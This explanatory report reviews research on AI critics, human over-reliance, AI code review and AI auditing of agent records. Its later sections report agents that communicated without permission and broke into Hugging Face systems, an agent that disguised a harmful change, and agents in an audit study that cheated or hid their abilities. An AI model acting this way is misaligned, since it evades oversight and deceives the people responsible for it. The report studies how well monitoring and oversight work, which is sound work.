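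King and Worthington's result is also not universal. They cite a comparison of 119 manuscripts at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, compared AI reviews of 40 manuscripts with 77 existing human reviews. Two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. As King and Worthington describe them, neither comparison involved people working with AI. The two results may differ because of the models, the human reviewers or the standards used to judge the reviews.

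### Planted errors in clinical trials

In another study from October 2026, a group led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 models on reports of clinical trials with methodological errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments. The models found 53 to 96% of the errors and people found 27%, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 99% on a newer set of papers.

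The human figure comes from an experiment published in 2008, in which 607 reviewers read three papers without knowing that researchers had planted errors in them. It therefore doesn't come from reviewers working under the same conditions today. Low detection rates among human reviewers are still plausible. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment, possibly the same one, in which reviewers found an average of three of nine planted errors in trial reports, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

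Discussions of the 2008 papers might also have been in a model's training data. To reduce this risk, the researchers added trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error, as Гоменюк (2026) explains in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, judged the reviews against a fixed list of correct answers and were not told who had written each review.

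This measures recall more clearly than a preference between two reviews does. It does not measure precision, since a reviewer who lists every conceivable weakness will probably mention the planted errors. The errors were also of known types, and critics can do better on planted errors than on natural ones. Like King and Worthington, the researchers compared people against models and did not test the two working together.

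If these detection rates hold up, a person working with a model that finds 53% of the errors could still catch many that it missed, but with a model that finds 96%, even a perfect reviewer could catch only four more in every hundred. That reviewer would have to help mainly by removing false complaints.

### When a person's corrections start to do harm

Removing false comments also becomes harder to do well as critics become more precise. The table shows what would happen to 100 comments from critics of different precision if a reviewer deleted 60% of the false comments and 10% of the true ones.

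| True comments out of 100 | False comments deleted | True comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 5 |
| 80 | 12 | 8 |
| 90 | 6 | 9 |

The reviewer deletes six false comments for every true one with the least precise critic, but more true comments than false ones with the most precise critic. The reviewer deletes equal numbers of true and false comments when about 86% of the critic's comments are true.

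The reviewer might still be useful beyond this point if a false comment does more harm than a missing true one. But a better critic's remaining false comments may be more convincing, and the reviewer would then catch fewer than 60% of them. The reviewer may also delete true comments that are too technical to verify, especially on subjects where the reviewer has less expertise than the critic.

People may still have something to add to a strong critic. They may know what the user really wanted, or notice that an experiment answers the wrong question. But in the CriticGPT experiment, people helped mainly by deleting comments, which is the contribution most likely to lose its value as critics improve. Researchers could use King and Worthington's collection to test directly whether people and a critic find more errors together. They could give similar paid experts the AI's review along with the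 paper, then check the claims and omissions in reviews by the experts alone, the AI alone and the two together.

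## Do people notice when the AI assistant is wrong?

A reviewer can improve on an AI critic only by noticing which of its comments are wrong or what it has missed. Experiments with other kinds of AI assistance suggest that people often fail to do this. They may even accept mistakes from the AI that they would have avoided on their own.

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect or leaving a decision to the AI when that is inappropriate (*Show me the evidence*, 2026). But counting how often people accept wrong output can be misleading, because some of them would have given the same answer anyway (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). A stricter definition counts only people who accept a mistake and would have judged correctly without help. Researchers therefore compare people with and without the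 AI's help on the items it got wrong.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. With a critic, a reviewer can make the first kind of error by marking down sound code because of an invented bug, and the second by checking only the critic's comments and missing another bug.

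### Why average accuracy hides over-reliance

Assistance can make people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. If the two effects are about the same size, average accuracy hardly changes, so the assistance seems to have made no difference.

This happened in an October 2026 study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, in which Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled overseeing an AI system, such as deciding whether an assistant's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's.

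In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The candidates appeared in random order, and people could not see which one the model preferred or how confident it was. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the model's preferred answer was wrong.

The groups' overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But on questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the rest it rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet's own accuracy was 65.3%, so the change in the total should be:

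0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

This matches the reported fall. The next table shows the same result for 1,000 typical questions.

| Correct human answers | Sonnet right (653) | Sonnet wrong (347) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gave only eight fewer correct answers in total, but they corrected 56 fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

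In another condition, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini had got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

In the robot tasks, groups recognised unsafe detailed plans 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss that people had become more likely to approve unsafe plans.

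### How people lost correct judgements

Offering an alternative to the model's preferred answer was not enough to make people notice when that answer was wrong. On the questions about deception where the preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time.

In one example, a user asks an assistant which statement about eating disorders fits the user's demographic group. The assistant picks "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. When the user then asks about their gender, the assistant replies that it has no information about it. The dataset labels this reply deceptive, and all three people who judged it without help agreed. Sonnet offered both readings but strongly favored the one in which the reply was truthful. Two of the three people who saw Sonnet's readings chose that one.

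In another case, people apparently followed the model despite having doubts. A trading agent told its manager that it had received and considered an insider tip. All three unassisted people correctly judged that the message was not deceptive. The three who saw Sonnet's candidates all called it deceptive, but they were less confident than the unassisted people.

The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini often left nothing for them to fill in. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The choice of subtasks could also steer them. When people had to choose the better of two replies to a user, Gemini created a subtask about which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy, filled in the answer, and then suggested that reply as the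 better one overall. All three people with Gemini's help chose it, although the three without help had preferred the other reply, as had the original user.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate rounds, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements on the robot tasks, so a few careful people could have had a large effect on the results. The researchers also sorted questions by the answer each model gave on its own, which was not always the advice people saw. For example, on two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people.

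Some of the labels are debatable too. In one case, people seemed to have followed a verdict of "suspicious" that was labelled wrong, but the researchers read the transcript and found that the AI agent had leaked data. Most importantly, people in this study were given candidate answers and subtasks, not critiques of answers, so the figures don't measure how often a critic would mislead them.

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less harm. It showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. In both studies, people gained mainly where the model was right, but they became worse at correcting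 its mistakes only in the later one. The earlier result comes from just 122 questions.

### How much people could add

Shi and colleagues call the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong the "opportunity". For Sonnet and people without help it was:

opportunity = 0.347 × 36.7% = 12.7%

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions. On another 12.7%, called the "opportunity", Sonnet was wrong and people were right. Someone who could always tell which answer to use would therefore be right on 78.0% of questions. On 15.5% of questions, called the "risk", Sonnet was right and people were wrong. Replacing Sonnet's answer with the human one corrects an error on every question in the opportunity and introduces one on every question in the risk.

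Assistance with candidate answers reduced this opportunity to 0.347 × 20.6% = 7.1%, so the ideal combined score would be only 72.4%. People were nearly as accurate as before, but their answers were much less useful as a check on the model because they shared more of its mistakes.

A less accurate judge can be more useful alongside Sonnet if its mistakes overlap less with Sonnet's. Gemini was slightly more accurate than unassisted people, but its mistakes overlapped more with Sonnet's, as strong models' mistakes tend to. On the questions reserved for testing, the ideal combination of Sonnet and people would score 79.1%, while the ideal combination of Sonnet and Gemini would score 74.9%.

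### Choosing between the human and the model

In practice, nobody knows in advance which answer is right, so a program has to choose between the model's answer and a person's using an estimate. Researchers call this choice routing. A simple rule is to use the model's answer when its confidence is high and the person's answer otherwise.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. For each, they tested several routing rules and counted only the best one. Even so, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points less accurate than those of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. For Sonnet and unassisted people, the best rule reached 68.0% on the test questions. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, so routing gained about one of the 12 points available.

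Routing fails when the model is confident and wrong. One rule took five answers from the model and measured how often they agreed. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer each time. Sonnet's stated confidence was only somewhat better than chance as a guide to whether it was right. When one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, the right answer had the higher confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

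Routing questions between Sonnet and people also failed to undo the harm from assistance. One rule kept Sonnet's answer on 60 to 70% of questions, which removed most of the benefit of assisting people on questions Sonnet got right. But on questions Sonnet got wrong, the combined answers were still 7.2 percentage points less accurate when people had assistance than when they didn't.

Xu and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5-mini. The opportunity was 8.9%, and routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for their study to distinguish from chance. On questions about deception, the model's confidence did not help predict whether it was right.

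### A case where routing worked

Routing has worked better in fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict.

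The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited online averaged 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the valid runs as its confidence. When agreement was 62% or less, they replaced its verdict with the majority vote of several people. This applied to 280 sentences, on which the AI was 60.5% accurate and people 71.3%. The combined accuracy was:

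87.7% + (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 89.3%

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they still helped because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. People also found the sentences the AI was uncertain about harder, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the result may be slightly too favourable.

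When people also had quotations and search results from the AI, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time. The combined accuracy of people and the AI rose to 91.3%, higher than people alone, the AI alone or the combination without assistance.

### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

Jain and colleagues chose that form of help after testing nine forms on separate groups of people. Some groups saw only search results, while others saw combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The table compares three groups on the 280 uncertain sentences. The researchers do not state the figure marked "about", but it can be calculated from the others.

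| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The fullest explanation helped people most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Quotations and search results, the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, helped people when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong.

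Evidence can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, the AI might find a page with the correct date but misread the claim it was checking. A person who sees only the page may compare the dates and reach the right answer. If the same person also sees the AI's verdict and explanation, they may only check whether the explanation sounds reasonable. The quotations were also more dependable than the reasoning, because a program had confirmed that they came word for word from the search results.

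The verdict seems to have done most harm when something supported it. On the sentences the AI got wrong, a verdict alone did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, but a verdict with either a confidence score or evidence and reasoning did. Reasoning without a verdict also had no significant effect on these sentences, although people did slightly worse than without help.

Warnings and bonuses did not stop the assistant's mistakes from misleading people. The instructions and the display both told people that the assistant could be wrong. In a further test, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. They still did significantly worse on the questions the assistant got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdicts than when they worked alone.

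When the AI gave one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, people avoided over-relying on it, but their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people without help. They had twice as much text to read as with the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it.

Other experiments also found that a recommendation can mislead people, but their results on explanations differ. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a PDF document. Those who also saw a language model's explanation relied on the answers more, which led them to miss errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which everyone saw the model's verdict and could click to open two passages of evidence. Adding an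 explanation did not increase over-reliance. In that experiment, 64% of people opened both passages for every claim, and some used them to recognise misleading explanations.

Some of the difference may come from how much effort checking takes. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A specific comment like the one about "/safedir_private" is easy to check, but a reviewer may have to accept a vague claim about a program's logic without checking it.

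### What changed when people had practice

The gain from evidence did not last when Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of people, many of whom had practised on this task or similar ones. Without help, they averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences they averaged 74.1%, about the same as people with evidence had scored before.

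Evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. The fullest help, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, reduced people's accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. Routing still worked, since combined accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence.

A likely reason is that evidence had mainly helped beginners who couldn't search well. Once people could find good sources themselves, the AI's selection added little, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. The bonus experiment is consistent with this. Unassisted people who could earn a bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, and evidence then no longer gave a significant advantage.

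Practice also makes the earlier 91.3% harder to interpret. The people who used evidence in that round came from the whole pool, including those who had taken part before, while the unassisted people they were compared with came from the first round. In the fairer comparison between separate groups, evidence raised individual accuracy by 6 points on the uncertain sentences, or about 0.9 points on the full set. The reported gain in combined accuracy was 2 points, so some of it probably came from practice.

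### What this means for showing critiques to people

The closest test with real critiques concerns errors of omission. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs containing planted problems, from misleading documentation to logic bugs. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a review by GPT-4. The developers could delete or rewrite GPT-4's comments and add their own.

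Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had pointed to. GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. The typical final review mentioned 50%, whether or not the developer had started with GPT-4's review. The assisted reviews listed more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor, and the developers saved no time.

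GPT-4 missed 58 of every 100 planted problems. If the developers kept every planted problem it had found, they added only about 8 of those 58. This is a rough estimate, since it combines an average with a median. They may have added so few because the problems GPT-4 missed are also the hardest for people to find. But developers who started without GPT-4's comments found about half of all the planted problems, so those who started with the comments probably overlooked some that they would otherwise have found.

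In another condition, the researchers gave developers a complete list of the planted problems and told them an automated tool had written it. The developers kept nearly all of the list. They were therefore willing to accept good comments, and the main weakness of the ordinary GPT-4 reviews was that they left out problems.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted comments. If the two sets of findings were independent, the combined list would contain 1 − 0.5 × 0.58 = 71% of the planted problems, though in practice the findings would probably overlap more. In other kinds of decision, asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation has reduced over-reliance. Tufano and colleagues did not test this order, so for critiques it is still only a proposal.

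Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also help people stay aware of what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people became less willing to admit ignorance after they saw an AI's answer, even when it was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The researchers asked about small visual details in films and chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. A reviewer who cannot verify a critic's claim may feel similar pressure to accept or reject it. A form that asks whether and how the reviewer confirmed each claim would reveal these cases, but this is also untested.

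Another suggestion is for critics to give evidence with each comment. The passages that CriticGPT quoted show only where a supposed problem is, whereas the fact-checking study quoted outside sources that could settle whether a claim was true. For code, the equivalent would be an input that makes the program fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support. In that study, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed that something was wrong when the defect made a check fail, but when all the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. A critic that supplies a failing test would make a hidden defect visible. No experiment covered here compares how well people judge critiques with and without such evidence.

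The advice to leave out the verdict is harder to apply to critics. A fact-checking assistant can show a quotation and let people draw their own conclusion, but a critic has to say that something is wrong. It can still leave out an overall score or a recommendation to reject the answer. The closest equivalent in the fact-checking study, reasoning without verdicts, neither significantly misled people nor significantly improved their overall accuracy. A verdict may do less harm when people can easily check it. The assistant for debt cases gave verdicts and still helped law students, perhaps because it linked to the relevant pages.

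One very small trial suggests that a shared critique can make reviewers' judgements more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper based on the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four people, or they may have had less information than reviewers who read the whole paper. Ratings of a single paper cannot settle this. If shared critiques do make judgements more alike, agreement among raters who read the same one is weak evidence that they are right.

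An AI's influence on a group of reviewers can also distort measurements of the AI itself. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 people labelled quotations, and those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them. When the researchers used these labels to score the model, its scores on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who judges a critic against reviews written with its help could similarly overestimate it. Reviews by people who have not seen the critic's comments would be a safer standard.

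The effect of practice may matter most for RLHF, where the same people often rate answers for months. Help that improves a newcomer's judgement in a one-hour experiment might not improve an experienced rater's, or might make it worse. This is an inference from fact-checking, because none of these studies followed reviewers of critiques over time. A developer could test it by occasionally withholding the critique from some reviewers and comparing accuracy with and without it, separately for answers where the critic was right and where it was wrong.

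## What happens when critics are used in everyday work?

OpenAI has moved critics from experiments into daily software development. Its code reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, reads every change the company's engineers propose to their shared code. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

CriticGPT usually needed only a question and a short answer, but a change to a large program is harder to judge on its own. Suppose a developer alters a function so that it expects a time limit in minutes instead of seconds. The new lines look correct, but another file still passes 30, intended as 30 seconds. A critic that sees only the new lines can't find this bug. Most earlier tools saw only those lines and perhaps a little surrounding text, so they were fast but couldn't detect how a change affects the rest of the program.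 OpenAI's reviewer can search all of a project's files and run code. Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was not suitable for practical use.

### What an edit after a comment proves

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments are positive.

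An edit is useful evidence because it comes from someone who knows the project. Trębacz and colleagues also hired experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments, but the engineers struggled to tell whether a comment about someone else's code was correct. People can also misjudge comments on their own code. In a talk about the system, Trębacz describes dismissing comments on hers and discovering only after an hour's work that Codex was right. Some correct comments therefore probably lead to no edit.

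Some wrong comments probably do lead to a code change. An author may make a harmless edit because that is quicker than arguing. Authors also often use Codex to make the edit, so if Codex wrote the original code, the same model may have written, criticised and repaired it.

An edit doesn't prove that the problem has gone, either. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example in which a reviewer notices that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The code then goes through four more versions:

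| Version | What changes | Is the problem fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone reformats the line | No |
| 2 | The function rejects negative numbers but accepts zero | Partly |
| 3 | A helper function rejects both | Yes |
| 4 | A change to the helper lets zero through again | No longer |

A tool that marks a comment as resolved once the line has changed would do so at version 1. A test that tries only −3 would pass from version 2 onwards. Alenezi built artificial histories of this kind for 441 problems. The changed-line rule counted a problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. Alenezi deliberately included partial repairs and relapses, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the rule fails in real projects.

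OpenAI's figures also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Out of 1,000 changes written by Codex, about 640 receive no comment. Some of these may contain bugs that the reviewer missed, but in the records they look the same as sound changes. The 46% edit rate would be the same whether those 640 changes contained five serious bugs or 500.

Missed errors show up only later, if at all. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix. This is encouraging, but they give no numbers and no comparison with unreviewed changes, and the code-writing models may have improved over the same period.

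According to OpenAI, its customer Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tried a more direct test. Datadog reconstructed old changes that had contributed to real incidents and ran Codex on each one. The original reviewers had let all of these changes through, so the test includes errors that people missed. But it covers only errors serious enough to cause an incident, and a critic that flagged every change would do well on it. A fair version would also include old changes that caused no trouble.

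Trębacz also says that some people at OpenAI have begun to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. The company watches for this habit by tracking errors that remain after review, and in late 2025 it did not consider the habit a major problem. In the experiments on over-reliance, people often missed what the AI had missed, so a clean review may make the remaining errors harder to find.

### What independent studies found

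Anthropic runs its own AI reviewer on nearly every change its engineers make. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Many changes had been getting only a quick look, because each engineer was producing far more code than a year earlier. According to InfoQ (2026), the reviewer found something to report in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but a false finding is counted only if an engineer recognises it and marks it.

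Studies of public projects give less consistent results. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 projects. Someone on the project had marked the discussion as resolved for 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from Codex. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. The projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

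| What counts as success | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The author edits the code after a comment (OpenAI's own figures) | 46 to 53% | Not reported |
| Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 55 to 73% | Not reported |
| The project adopts the suggested code | 17% | 57% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the spread. An author can mark a discussion as resolved with one click, and may do so only because they are tired of it. Adopting a reviewer's exact code is a much higher standard, since an author who agrees with a comment may still write a different fix.

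The gap between AI and human suggestions is harder to dismiss because Zhong and colleagues judged both by the same standard. But human reviewers can often refuse to approve a change until the author complies, which AI reviewers usually can't do. People may also suggest specific code only when they feel sure of it. The data end in November 2025, so they don't cover the newest models. Adopted AI suggestions tended to add more code and complexity than adopted human ones.

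Comments that nobody marked as resolved may still be correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of such comments. In 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment, in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was incorrect. One agent asked for a check that already existed four lines higher up. These discussions are a small and unusual sample, since only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply. The rest may have been wrong, trivial or unread.

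Developers were most likely to resolve comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, and less likely to resolve long, complicated ones. A company that trains its critic to increase the share of comments resolved could therefore end up with one that flags easy fixes more readily than important problems.

### Who still reads the code?

As agents write more code, people are doing less of the reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that aimed to double its developers' output. The company reached that target after ten months, but by then there was more code than people could review, and automated tools had taken over part of the reviewing.

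*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines agent-written changes in public projects that had any recorded review. It finds that AI agents alone reviewed 57.6% of these changes, people and AI both reviewed 34.3%, and people alone reviewed 8.1%. Some project maintainers may have read changes without leaving a comment. Many of the comments people left were instructions to an agent rather than remarks about the code.

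An agent may also review its own work. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing code it had written itself. If a model tends to overlook its own mistakes, a second reading helps least when the same model does it.

It is still unclear whether the shift has made software worse. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that projects accepted 45.2% of changes that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Using a method based partly on keywords, they also judged most of the AI comments on abandoned changes to be noise. But people probably choose to review the changes they might want to accept, so the lower rate may reflect which changes people ignored rather than the quality of the AI's comments.

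*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group as *Human-AI Synergy*, covers 1.02 million changes in 207 projects. Reviews that an AI agent started, or that involved several agents, led to faster decisions in two of the three groups of projects. Quality did not improve, and most ways of combining people with AI had more warning signs than review by people alone.

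Both measures have weaknesses. One warning sign in the review process is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. An AI tool that reviews everything will trigger this sign even if it does excellent work. The researchers measured speed in days per thousand lines of code, so if a 200-line change and a 2,000-line change both take two days, the second looks ten times faster. This could favor agents, which tended to take part in reviews of larger changes.

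Controlled trials are more convincing, but the available ones measured time. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that an AI reviewer shortened reviews in an experiment with more than 200 engineers. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who saw AI-written fixes beside their comments took 5.5% longer, and the delay disappeared when only the code's author could see the fixes. Neither result shows whether more or fewer errors reached users, which matters most for a critic.

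### Investigators who could not read the evidence

A person can usually still read a code change if they have to, but records of what AI agents have done can be far too long for a person to read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing communicated with each other without permission and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

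METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI, with about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. Many records ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one record and about 65 working years to read them all.

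The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of other agents. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". Their job was broader than a critic's, since they had to work out what had happened as well as what was wrong with it, but people had the same difficulty checking AI findings about AI behaviour.

To check the work, the investigators read selected passages themselves and compared them with the analysts' accounts. To test whether their collection was complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also compared their reconstruction of when each action took place with 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI.

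These last two checks worked well because each had a definite answer. Checking the analysts' interpretations was much harder. A short passage often made no sense without a lot of context, and the analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. At 500 words a page, just reading them would take one person over 30 hours. METR says the investigators had to defer substantially to the analysts.

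Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful change with an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated how serious the behaviour was.

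A second opinion from the same model therefore gave little protection. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators, though they saw no sign of this. METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but says the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without the analysts.

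### How many false alarms would people have to read?

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well AI auditors do this kind of work, using agent records that people had already labelled for misconduct. Some agents had cheated on a task, and others had hidden what they were able to do. When the researchers allowed auditors to wrongly flag 5% of the innocent records, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating and about 80% of cases of hidden ability.

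How much work a 5% false-alarm rate creates depends on how common misconduct is. The table applies the weaker result, 80% detection, to 10,000 records.

| Share of records with misconduct | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Records to read per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 63 |

If 100 of 10,000 records are bad, people have to read 575 flagged records to confirm 80 of the bad ones, and they still miss the other 20. Reading the flagged records takes nearly 290 hours at half an hour each. That is far less than reading all 10,000 would take, but long records like those in the METR investigation would need far more than half an hour each. Catching the last 20 bad records would mean accepting more false alarms, which is why Hall and Thompson consider current auditors unsuitable where people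 must find nearly every case.

They think auditors are much better at estimating how common misconduct is overall, which doesn't require anyone to confirm each case. If f is the share of records flagged, the share with misconduct can be estimated as:

p = (f − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

With 575 flags in 10,000 records, f is 5.75% and p is 1%. But when misconduct is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 575 flags would mean 2.3% of the records were bad. An auditor's error rates could easily shift by this much on unfamiliar records, so someone would still have to check a sample by hand.

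The 80% figure may not carry over to real cases either. The researchers typically created their examples of hidden ability by telling a model to sabotage a task, then removing that instruction from the record. These examples may differ from misconduct that arises on its own, just as inserted bugs may differ from natural ones.

### When findings outrun the people who must act on them

A correct finding is useful only once someone confirms it and fixes the fault. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find security flaws in important software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been tracking what happened to the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports their status at the start of November.

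| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The last four rows add up to the number in the register. Only about 4% of the flaws left after removing duplicates and withdrawals had a recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the total had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, while recorded fixes had grown by 15.

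The first delay occurs before anyone notifies a maintainer, while possible flaws wait for human review. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its models found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. At that pace, the number of unreviewed flaws grows by more than 3,800 a month. Anthropic identifies human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck.

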